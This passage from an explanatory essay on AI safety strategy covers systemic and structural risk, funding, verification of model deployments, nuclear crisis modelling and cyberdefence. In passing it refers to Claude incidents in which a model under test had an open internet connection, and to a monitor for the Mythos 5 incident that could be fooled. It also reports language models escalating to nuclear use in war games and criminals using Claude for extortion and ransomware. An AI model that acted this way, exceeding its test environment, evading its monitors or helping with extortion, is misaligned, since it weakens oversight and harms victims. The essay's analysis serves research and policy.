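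The test has two weaknesses. Someone has to predict the side effects before the research is done, and that person is often a researcher who wants to do it. The test also sets a limit on side effects, when it would be more useful to weigh them against the benefits. A security tool that sped up general AI progress by a day might still be worth building if it prevented the theft of a dangerous model.

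For cyberdefence, the two questions also now have conflicting answers because general models have improved. Hendrycks expected better general models to improve defences by analysing code better. A security team that builds on such a model has little need to advance AI itself, so its externalities are low. But the better the general model, the less the team's specialised research may add.

### The argument for norms and institutions

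The argument that follows from the structural perspective of Zwetsloot and Dafoe has a different shape:

1. In many situations, a change in one agent's behaviour leaves the level of risk about the same.
2. A researcher or laboratory is one agent.
3. Therefore, lowering the risk in these situations takes coordinated norms and institutions.
4. Designing norms and institutions needs social scientists and historians.
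5. Therefore, the AI safety research community must widen and study collective action, meaning how groups achieve things that no member could achieve alone.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that many "AI for good" projects had been designed for a single company or country, although many other significant risks were beyond the reach of any one of them. They considered it appropriate for a single company or country to work on some problems, such as accidental bias in its own algorithms. They did not estimate how many risks were beyond the reach of a single company or country.

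The argument is most vulnerable where it infers from one agent's weakness that norms are needed. In the one-agent test, we imagine that a single agent behaves differently while everyone else keeps the same options. But a researcher who publishes a useful tool gives everyone else a new option.

The twenty skiers from the avalanche example show how much this can matter. By becoming perfectly safe, one skier could lower the total risk by only about 1.4 percentage points. Suppose that this skier instead draws a map of the weak snow, which halves the 10% risk from anyone who uses it:

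| Skiers who use the map | Calculation | Risk of an avalanche |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.9²⁰ | 88% |
| Ten | 1 − 0.9¹⁰ × 0.95¹⁰ | 79% |
| All twenty | 1 − 0.95²⁰ | 64% |

One agent has now lowered the risk by up to 24 percentage points without any treaty or law. A researcher is one agent, but that doesn't mean their work affects only one agent's behaviour.

Hendrycks and colleagues argued for starting safety research early because it could lower the cost of building safe systems and so reduce the pressure on companies to take shortcuts. Regulators could also set higher standards that are easier to act on and less intrusive if researchers had already created solutions. For example, a regulator can hardly require every developer to detect attempts to steal its models until a working detector exists.

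The most obvious limit of this reply, shown in the middle row of the table, is that a map helps only if people use it. One research area in the 2022 post is "power-averseness", or training AI systems not to gain more power than they need. Hendrycks lists the criticism that this could make the systems less valuable, especially in war: "What military wants this functionality, unless there is international coordination?" Here, militaries would need an international norm before they adopted the tool. In other cases, competitors might use a cheaper safety measure to move faster, which would cancel some of the benefit.

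Shared tools can also spread mistakes. Irregular's test with the mistaken company name spread one among its customers, and a widely used safety tool with a hidden flaw could do the same on a larger scale.

The structural argument therefore needs a small correction. Where one agent's behaviour makes little difference, lowering the risk requires something that affects many agents together, such as a norm, an institution or a shared tool. Tools mostly change what companies can do, and norms change what they gain or lose by doing it. If companies want to be safer but don't know how, a tool may be enough. If they know how but find it too expensive, they need a much cheaper tool or different incentives.

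### What it takes to create a norm

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought norms would be hard to create. The parties need to understand the problem in similar enough ways and agree on where to draw the lines. They also need the technical means to monitor those lines and the political means to punish violations credibly, and even then they might fail.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe cited two treaties as encouraging cases where nations held off the unintended effects of a technology, "at least for a while". The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's missiles, until the United States left it in 2002. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Institutions like these can depend on the work of engineers. Under the missile treaty, for example, each side used satellites and other technical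 means to check that the other was complying.

The case for bringing in social scientists and historians is that many of them study how wars, segregation or climate change can come about without anyone necessarily intending them. People who worked on misuse had been learning from biotechnology experts, and people who worked on accidents had been learning from machine learning scientists and engineers. Neither group had much reason to study how competition between companies or states escalates.

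Research on organisational drift suggests that social science expertise is useful. Diane Vaughan's idea of normalised deviance, for example, describes a kind of failure that nobody could find by inspecting the *Challenger*'s rocket seals. This is some evidence that social scientists can find causes that engineers miss. It is weaker evidence that they can design institutions that remove those causes, which is harder and is also the work of lawyers, diplomats and regulators.

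Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that social scientists outside economics and a few other areas had been slow to pay attention to AI, and that they would have to work closely with technical experts to understand what AI systems can do. The essay therefore supports adding people to the research community but gives no reason to replace those already there.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *What Is AI Safety?* by defining the field. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Many safety researchers would probably agree if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the field often behaves as though only future catastrophes counted, and treats work on privacy, misinformation or concentrated economic power as marginal. They think this matters because a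 field's boundaries affect who collaborates with whom, what researchers read and whom politicians consult as experts.

Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, a historian of arms races would qualify as an AI safety researcher as readily as a programmer, but the definition does not settle which of them a funder should support. They say that people should judge each effort on its merits, which is sensible but favours work whose merits are easy to measure. A programmer can report that a new detector catches 95% of intrusions, while a historian who helps diplomats avoid a bad treaty may never be able to show that the treaty would have been bad.

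They also object to the increasingly popular idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. In this they differ somewhat from Hendrycks and Mazeika, who took many of their concepts from that field, but both pairs want researchers to look beyond the model.

The two arguments' conclusions are compatible, since some researchers can build tools while others study institutions. They conflict when an organisation has to decide how to use its limited staff and budget.

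### What Google DeepMind left out

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, which Dafoe helped to write, cites the 2019 essay on structural risks but leaves those risks out of its scope. Shah and colleagues argue that structural risks form a much bigger category than the other types of risk, and that each may need its own approach. They add that an AI developer is badly placed to address them, because they often require new norms or institutions. A single technical fix for most of them is also unlikely, because even deciding what counts as a solution may take a political discussion among many groups.

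This is closer to an application of the essay than a retreat from it. If one company's behaviour has little effect on a risk, the company has a reason to concentrate on risks it can reduce. But every developer could reason the same way and leave the problem to institutions that don't yet exist.

Shah and colleagues see a role for technical work in solving structural problems. Their main example is research on training models to follow any chosen target, which would let governments regulate AI with "fuzzy specifications". A law might require a chatbot to treat customers fairly, although no programmer can write an exact rule for fairness. Lawmakers would still have to pass such a law, but it would be much easier to enforce if developers knew how to train a model to follow a vague instruction reliably.

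They also say that technical solutions are only half of the picture, and warn that without a broad consensus on standards, competitive pressure could cause a race to the bottom on safety. They hope that publishing their approach will help build that consensus. This is a small attempt to influence many developers at once, despite the decision about scope.

Google DeepMind's plan includes some systemic safety work under another name. Its approach to misuse includes "societal readiness" measures, which use AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by quickly repairing security flaws in critical infrastructure. Hendrycks and colleagues would call such repairs cyberdefence. The plan thus includes tools that improve a model's surroundings, but leaves the design of institutions to others.

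### The UK's systemic safety programme

The UK government has funded systemic safety as a field of its own. Its AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, uses the term more broadly than Hendrycks and colleagues did. The institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* says the field aims to understand and reduce the wider societal risks of deploying AI, beyond the capabilities of individual models. The institute wanted to know, for instance, what could go wrong when schools, hospitals and banks adopt advanced AI, and how AI agents might affect one another outside the laboratory. The remedies it proposed included guidelines, information sharing and new governance mechanisms as well as technical tools.

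The British definition covers both directions of effect described in the 2019 essay. It also drops the requirement that the research apply machine learning, so a sociologist or a safety inspector can do systemic safety research under it but not under the original definition.

The first phase was worth £4 million of an £8.5 million fund, with the rest to follow in later phases, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. More than 300 teams applied. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, and an expert panel assessed those before the AI Security Institute made the final choice. The institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* names the winning projects, which each received up to £200,000.

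Some of the 20 projects are close to the 2021 agenda. A team at Oxford is studying the safety of AI agents that control a computer's operating system, and another group with members in Oxford and Canada is working on agents that check whether information is true. Others concern people and organisations. Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London leads a project on how workplaces can counter systemic risks, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive is involved in one on hazardous industries.

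Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham leads a project on how to investigate and learn from systemic AI safety incidents. The project could help fill the gap in incident records, which seldom include causes such as deadlines and budgets.

Three of the 20 titles concern interactions among AI agents in games, telecommunications and cooperative systems. The institute wants to learn from the work on games whether agents can start to compete or collude when no designer intended it. None of the titles refers to competition between AI developers or to agreements between states. The programme is therefore broader than the original idea of systemic safety, but leaves out some of the dangers that most worried Zwetsloot and Dafoe.

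The AI Security Institute expected results within about 12 months, so the first projects should have finished by 2026. Its *Grants* page, whose text dates from around mid-2025, describes the 20 projects as under way and applications as closed, and does not announce a second phase. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, it expects to run further academic grant programmes. Some of these could include systemic safety.

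### How the money is distributed

The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a larger programme it funds with international partners. The project's first grants went to teams in eight countries (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*). In October 2026, the UK government announced further spending on AI security, including two cyberdefence schemes described in Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

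| Programme | Funding | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic safety grants, first phase | £4 million | 20 research projects |
| Alignment Project, first grants | £27 million | 60 research projects |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | AI agents that strengthen cyberdefence |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | AI tools that find weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy |

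Systemic projects received a quarter of the 80 research grants in the table but only about an eighth of the research money. Three of the 80 projects, less than 4%, study interacting agents, although some of the alignment projects may also touch on the subject. These figures cover one institute that set up a special programme for systemic safety, so systemic safety's share of safety research worldwide could well be smaller. In 2022, Hendrycks thought that few researchers were working on cooperative AI.

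A lack of interested researchers does not seem to explain the difference in funding. The systemic programme received about 75 applications for every million pounds it awarded, and the Alignment Project, which had more than 800 applicants, received about 30. This comparison is rough because smaller grants attract more applications per pound. But both programmes turned down more than nine in ten applicants, which suggests that systemic safety research could have put more money to use.

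The two cyberdefence schemes are worth more than 30 times as much as the first systemic grants. The amounts are not directly comparable, because the schemes will mostly pay for working defences rather than research. Still, the schemes show that a government will spend heavily on AI tools that improve the environment around AI systems when the danger is familiar and urgent. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the plans to growing concern about cyber risks. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

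### Technical governance research

Technical governance research helps people make, monitor and enforce rules about AI. Both arguments support it, because auditing tools can improve an AI system's surroundings, and norms need technical monitoring. The AI Security Institute similarly describes its purpose as rigorous research "to enable advanced AI governance".

In 2026, for example, the institute compared the cyber abilities of leading open and closed AI models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps it on its own servers and can restrict who uses it. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

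A regulator can use this result to judge what a restriction would achieve. Suppose a company develops a closed model that is dangerously good at hacking and offers it only to approved security teams. If the gap stays the same, attackers may be able to download a comparable open model four to seven months after the restricted release. The restriction would still be worthwhile if the security teams used those months to fix the flaws the model can find. But to keep the ability from attackers permanently, the regulator would also need an agreement with the developers of open models.

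The measurement quantifies the one-agent test. In this case, a single developer's caution delays widespread danger by months and may not change much else. The estimate is uncertain because two models with similar test scores may not be equally useful in a real attack. The delay could also be longer for a model that few people can use, because developers of open models sometimes learn from the outputs of closed ones.

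Measuring abilities is easier than verifying that a company keeps its promises. Imagine that several developers agree to use only models that have passed an independent safety test. Each will want to know that the others are complying, but none will want to hand over its model or its customers' messages. One of the UK's systemic safety grants went to work relevant to this problem. Marios Kogias and Hamed Haddadi of Imperial College London lead C3Infer, a framework for "compartmentalized, confidential, and certified" inference. (Inference is the use of a trained model to produce answers.)

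There are several ways to certify which model a company is running. A common approach in computer security, applied to AI, would go like this:

1. An auditor tests a model and computes a digital fingerprint of its files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them.
2. The company loads the model into a protected part of a computer chip, which computes the fingerprint again.
3. The chip signs the result with a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
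4. A regulator checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints, without ever seeing the model or the messages it processes.

If the fingerprints match, the regulator knows that this chip is running the approved model, but not what the company is running on other chips. The method therefore works only alongside a way to track the company's hardware. It also reveals nothing about the environment the model runs in. In the Claude incidents, a matching fingerprint would have confirmed that the right model was in the test but would not have revealed the open internet connection.

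Auditors could look for problems like that by checking a random sample of a company's records. If a fraction *f* of the records contains a violation and the auditors examine *n* records, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When 1% of records contain a violation, a sample of 300 will include one about 95% of the time. But the Claude incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 simulations. Even at one in 10,000, a sample of 300 would include a violation only 3% of the time, and the auditors would have to examine about 30,000 records to reach 95%.

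People can't read that many long records carefully, which is a good reason to build machine learning tools for auditors. A program could scan every record and pass the suspicious ones to a human, but it would have to be harder to fool than the monitor Anthropic tried on the Mythos 5 incident. If the tool used an existing model, it would also meet the condition about capabilities externalities fairly easily. Many regulators and companies could share it.

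Someone still has to operate the tools, and rivals may not trust each other's inspectors. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for proposals, suggests that countries other than the United States and China could supply independent evaluators and act as neutral parties in verifying agreements. The foundation and its partner expected to award about $10 million for work on how such countries can help make AI safer, and invited researchers and writers as well as "builders" to apply. An agreement between rival powers would need both engineers who can make a check hard to cheat and people who understand what would persuade each government to accept the result.

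## Nuclear crises: better judgement or safer incentives

Both frameworks use nuclear weapons as an example but draw different lessons. Hendrycks and colleagues described how reliable weapons became dangerous during the Cold War because leaders misunderstood one another, and proposed AI tools to improve leaders' forecasts and decisions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe considered a future in which AI might find the weapons that states now hide, which would put pressure on even well-meaning leaders to strike first. Better forecasts change what leaders believe, whereas hiding the weapons again would change what they stand to gain or lose by striking first.

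The second worry concerns second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. States protect this ability by putting missiles on submarines or mobile launchers and by making their command systems hard to destroy. According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, an aggressor who believes that the defender lacks this capability has a greater incentive to attack first. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that it remained to be seen how plausible it was that AI would expose second-strike forces.

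### When a leader would strike first

A small model with invented numbers shows how the two remedies interact. Suppose a leader in a crisis can either wait or strike first. Waiting leads to a loss of 100 if the enemy attacks and no loss otherwise, so if the leader believes the chance of an attack is *p*, the expected loss from waiting is 100*p*. Striking first leads to a loss of *L*, mainly because the enemy retaliates with whatever weapons survive. A leader who wants to minimise the expected loss strikes if *p* is greater than *L*/100.

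*L* might be 90 if the enemy's forces are secure, because retaliation would be devastating, but only 10 if those forces are exposed. Suppose the leader mistakenly puts the chance of an attack at 0.95, and a good forecast corrects this to 0.2.

| Enemy's forces | *L* | Leader strikes if *p* exceeds | Before the forecast (*p* = 0.95) | After the forecast (*p* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 90 | 0.9 | Strikes | Waits |
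| Exposed | 10 | 0.1 | Strikes | Strikes |

The forecast prevents a war only if the enemy's forces are secure. If they are exposed, an accurate forecast could start one, because a complacent leader who thought the chance of an attack was 5% would wait, but would strike on learning that it was 20%. Secure forces are not enough by themselves, since a leader who is wrongly 95% sure of an attack strikes whether or not the enemy's forces are secure. Forecasting tools therefore seem most useful where the incentives are already fairly safe.

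A low threshold also makes false alarms more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI made preventive strikes feasible, nuclear powers would have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. In the model, a doubtful radar signal that suggests a 15% chance of attack would be enough to move a leader whose threshold is 0.1, but not one whose threshold is 0.9. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes a real false alarm in September 1983, when a Soviet early warning system reported an incoming American strike.

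So far the model has treated the enemy's chance of attacking as fixed, but it depends on how afraid the enemy is. Suppose that both sides' forces are exposed and that *L* varies between leaders, with every value from 0 to 20 equally likely. Each side also thinks there is a 5% chance that the other will attack whatever happens. That is enough to make a leader strike if *L* is below 5, as it is for a quarter of leaders. Each side must therefore raise its estimate of the chance of attack to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.25, or about 29%. This is above every leader's threshold, so both sides now have a reason to strike first and expect the other to attack.

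With secure forces and an *L* between 80 and 100, the same 5% chance would frighten neither side and stay at 5%. The economist Thomas Schelling called this kind of spiral the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. A forecaster could not easily calm the two sides, because once both are afraid, an accurate forecast is that an attack is likely.

### Poor information and the inability to commit

The political scientist James Fearon drew a distinction in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that fits the two rows of the table. War is costly, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon asked why rational states sometimes fail to reach one, and gave two main answers.

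Poor information can keep two rival states from reaching a settlement. Each knows more than the other about its own strength and resolve and has a reason to exaggerate them, so each may misjudge what the other would accept. Even if both know everything relevant, they may fail to settle because neither can trust the other to keep to the agreement. A large advantage from striking first creates this commitment problem, because a promise not to attack is hard to believe when the state making it would gain by breaking it.

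Forecasting tools are meant to help prevent wars caused by poor information. But Fearon's account suggests that even these wars are difficult to prevent with better analysis, because rivals often deliberately hide the missing information. An AI system with access to every newspaper would still have no record of the orders an enemy president gave that morning, and some of what the newspapers report may be a bluff.

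### AI forecasters against human experts

In 2022, Hendrycks considered forecasting for political leaders fairly far beyond the abilities of AI models, but current models are no longer that far off. Researchers usually compare AI systems with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described a system whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from theirs.

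The main public comparison of AI and human forecasters is ForecastBench. Its questions come either from regularly updated data, such as share prices or records of armed conflict, or from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. A test for a difference between it and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so a gap of the size observed could easily be due to chance.

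A score of 50 on ForecastBench is equivalent to always guessing even odds, and 100 is perfect foresight, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Harford's newspaper column *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟* gives scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for ordinary people.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, disputes the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human scores date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. It also suspects that some AI systems mostly copy market prices. An earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

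The objection about old scores is fair, but a contest with current human forecasters gave a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professionals from the forecasting platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition with hundreds of entrants, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

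It is less clear that these systems can answer the questions a leader would ask in a crisis. Good Judgment points out that even the benchmark's market questions include whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A president is more likely to ask a conditional question, such as what the enemy will do if the air force puts its bombers on alert. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, and experts interviewed for that post still thought AI was worse at them than top superforecasters.

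The progress also came largely from outside safety research. AI companies spent huge sums on better general models, and start-ups built forecasting systems on top of them. Hendrycks advised asking how much general progress would help with a problem anyway, and it turned out to help ordinary forecasting a great deal. Safety researchers could probably add more by working on conditional questions or evidence that an adversary has planted.

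### Language models in simulated crises

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted AI to advise leaders as well as make forecasts. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested what language models recommend. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. In about half of them, a nuclear-armed state in a crisis had to choose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers.

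In the crises, each model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of its answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. However, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts but not on others. A leader who asked the same question twice might therefore get different advice.

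Consistency would not make the advice safe, because the most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often. Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, so the results don't show whether the models are more or less dangerous than human advisers.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play out whole crises as leaders of rival nuclear powers, in 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The simulation sometimes replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

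| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from simulated accidents that made an already extreme choice worse. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

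These rates of nuclear use are far higher than in the study by Jensen and colleagues, probably in part because each game lasted many turns and gave the models a rival to defeat. The games are a poor guide to how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike, but they show how much the situation can change a model's behaviour. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. When a deadline would make defeat final, it used them in every game and won 75% of its games. Payne notes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

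The deadline is much like exposed forces in the first-strike model, because it gives each side more to lose by waiting. An AI adviser that seems restrained in a test may therefore recommend escalation when the incentives change, just as a human leader might. But judgement still made some difference. In a scenario about fear of a first strike, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for offensive ones and de-escalated, while Gemini chose all-out war by the fourth turn.

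### Over-reliance and rare events

The games also illustrate Nassim Taleb's objection that forecasts create a false sense of security. The models usually predicted their opponents well, but in one game a forecast failed on the turn that mattered most. After GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns, Gemini reasonably predicted that it would again stay below the nuclear threshold. GPT-5.2 instead ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war.

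Ordinary scoring does little to correct this weakness. ForecastBench bases its scores on the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the error adds (*q* − *p*)² to the expected score. A forecast of 60% when the true chance is 70% adds 0.01, while a forecast of 0% when the true chance of nuclear war is 1% adds only 0.0001.

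The mistake would also take many crises to detect. If each of 100 crises carries a 1% risk of war, there is still a 37% chance that none leads to war, which would give the forecaster who always said "zero" a perfect record. A system could therefore match the superforecasters on a benchmark and still be badly wrong about the risk its users care about most.

The Soviet Union once used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. It did not prevent a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise. *Out of the Loop Again* attributes the scare partly to bias. A program can make a leader's fears look objective if frightened officials choose its data.

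RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* suggests a use for AI that depends less on accurate probabilities. It argues that AI should map the ways a crisis could develop, and could examine millions of scenarios where human staff examine a handful. This resembles the advisory tool that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. Such a tool would help with Taleb's objection if it drew attention to an unlikely but disastrous path, although someone would still have to decide which of the millions of scenarios to show a busy leader.

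### Whether nuclear forces can stay hidden

Better advice would matter less if AI made a first strike much more attractive. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* lists some of the difficult things an attacker must do at once to prevent retaliation: stop the enemy from launching on warning, destroy all its submarines within minutes, and find any mobile launchers. One surviving submarine could be enough for a devastating reply because it can carry many warheads.

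Suppose that the enemy has five submarines at sea, that the attacker finds and destroys each one independently with the same probability, and that *L* is 90 if any survive and 0 if none do. The expected value of *L* then falls as tracking improves:

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all five | Expected *L* | Leader strikes if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 87 | 0.87 |
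| 90% | 59% | 37 | 0.37 |
| 99% | 95% | 4 | 0.04 |

Even an attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each submarine would face a 41% chance of retaliation. An improvement from 90% to 99% is much more dangerous than it sounds. The leader's decision would then also depend on whether the chance of an enemy attack was above or below 4%, and a good forecasting record is little evidence that someone can judge probabilities that low.

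Analysts disagree about how far AI will move states down this table. Rodriguez (2026) interviewed Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*. They think AI probably won't end deterrence, and that its ability to give one state dominance will remain limited as long as that state's rivals can retaliate. AI Frontiers is more worried that a state with a large lead in AI could carry out a disarming strike. Both positions are judgements about future technology, and neither rests on a public demonstration that anyone can track a whole submarine fleet.

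A state may react to this danger before it becomes real. Horowitz (2026) argues that the more confident nuclear-armed states are in their second-strike capabilities, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. For example, some American analysts suggested in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI because new weapons leave so little time to react. A state that fears for the survival of its nuclear forces could therefore accept a greater risk of accidents.

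Governments have deliberately made incentives safer before. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks co-wrote, says the superpowers agreed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because they realised that missile defences could upset the balance between them. A similar limit on tracking submarines would be harder to verify. Missile defences need large radars and interceptors that satellites can photograph, but a navy could improve its tracking by running better software on its existing sensor data.

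States can also act alone, by building quieter submarines or more mobile launchers. This makes a first strike less attractive to the other side without requiring its trust. AI advisers might also help leaders judge accurately whether their own forces would survive such a strike. A leader who wrongly thinks those forces are vulnerable will overestimate the enemy's temptation to attack. But a state that had learned to track its rival's submarines would have a strong reason to keep this secret, so the rival's advisers might have little evidence of the danger.

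## Cyberdefence: defensive tools and the balance between attack and defence

Governments already keep some flaws in rivals' software secret, because they can exploit a flaw only until the rival finds and fixes it. AI makes such flaws easier to find. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted researchers to build tools for defenders, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe worried about how states would behave if AI helped attackers more than defenders.

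### The cybersecurity dilemma

The offence-defence balance compares the cost of attacking with the cost of defending. Offence has the advantage if, say, a hospital must spend £1 million to stop an attack that costs the attacker £10,000.

In the cybersecurity dilemma, a state enters a rival's network for defensive reasons, such as learning what attacks the rival is preparing, but the intrusion looks aggressive if the rival discovers it. An intruder who can read the files on a power company's computers can often delete them too, so the victim can't easily tell a spy from a saboteur. Breaking into a well-guarded network may also take months, so a state that wants to be able to strike back in a crisis has to break in during peacetime, which makes its rival more suspicious.

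Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted in 2019 that many people feared AI would strengthen offence more than defence. If it did, states would feel more pressure to break into each other's networks first and to escalate quickly in a crisis, much as they would if their nuclear forces were vulnerable to attack.

Better defences could reduce this pressure, because an attack that will probably fail is less tempting. In 2022, Hendrycks gave this as one reason for cyberdefence research, so the systemic safety programme also aims to change incentives. But the dilemma would remain, because a state that expels a rival's spies also takes away some of the rival's early warning, which may make the rival more nervous.

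### Why finding flaws helps both sides

Hendrycks and colleagues described cybersecurity as a way to make attacks require more resources. They feared that AI would give attackers many new options that need almost no effort, and that attack and defence would have less in common than before. They therefore preferred clearly defensive tools, such as threat detectors, which attackers can use for little except checking whether a new virus escapes detection.

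The 2021 agenda also proposed using machine learning to find vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an outsider misuse a program. This work is harder to classify because an attacker can break in using the same knowledge a defender needs to fix the flaw.

The outcome depends partly on who gets the tool first. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, an attacker's tool has a 30% chance of finding each one, and one flaw is enough to break in.

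| Defender's chance of fixing each flaw first | Calculation | Attacker's chance of finding a way in |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 − 0.7²⁰ | 99.9% |
| 80% | 1 − 0.94²⁰ | 71% |
| 95% | 1 − 0.985²⁰ | 26% |
| 99% | 1 − 0.997²⁰ | 6% |

If attackers and defenders use the same AI model to look for flaws, they will tend to find the same ones, so a defender who runs it first can remove most of what the attacker would have found. People often say that offence has the advantage because a defender who fixes most flaws is still vulnerable through the rest, but that argument assumes that the two sides' tools find flaws independently.

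Fixes also have to reach the computers that need them. When a software company publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, so people who delay installing it may be in more danger than before. Finding flaws faster can therefore help attackers if owners don't also install fixes faster.

Some owners can't install patches at all. Hospital scanners and factory controllers may run for decades on software that nobody maintains. Finding another flaw in such a machine does little to help its owner, but a program that detects intruders might help, and so would disconnecting the machine from the internet. The clearly defensive tools are therefore most valuable where patching fails.

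### What AI has found

In 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which programs had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. The finalists' programs found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. This was good evidence that AI could help with repair as well as discovery, although the contest could not measure how quickly users would install the repairs.

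In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave companies such as Microsoft, Google and Apple access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to search for flaws. Within weeks, they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. That figure does not measure how many were fixed. An engineer who took a day to check and fix each flaw would need about 40 years to get through 10,000.

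Checking results can be a bottleneck even when discovery is automatic. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that anyone can verify a complete attack by running the code, but more subtle results often need human experts to check them. Even a computer-checked proof is useful only if someone has stated the theorem correctly.

Less is known about attackers. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes several criminals whom Anthropic had caught using Claude by August 2025. One used Claude as an agent to steal data and extort victims, and let it choose which data to steal and how much money to demand. Another, with little technical skill, used it to build ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) and sold this as a service. These cases support the 2021 prediction that AI would lower the skill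 needed for hacking. They don't show how common AI-assisted attacks are or how many would have happened without AI, and a company sees only the misuse of its own models.

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 others had warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported its release). They were particularly concerned about hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure. But they also thought AI gave defenders a chance to fix weaknesses that had built up for years, and called this period the "defenders' window", quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

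Some of the signatories sell AI and security services, so they gain if customers take the warning seriously. But the warning is consistent with the AI Security Institute's finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only months in cyber ability.

### Restricted release to defenders

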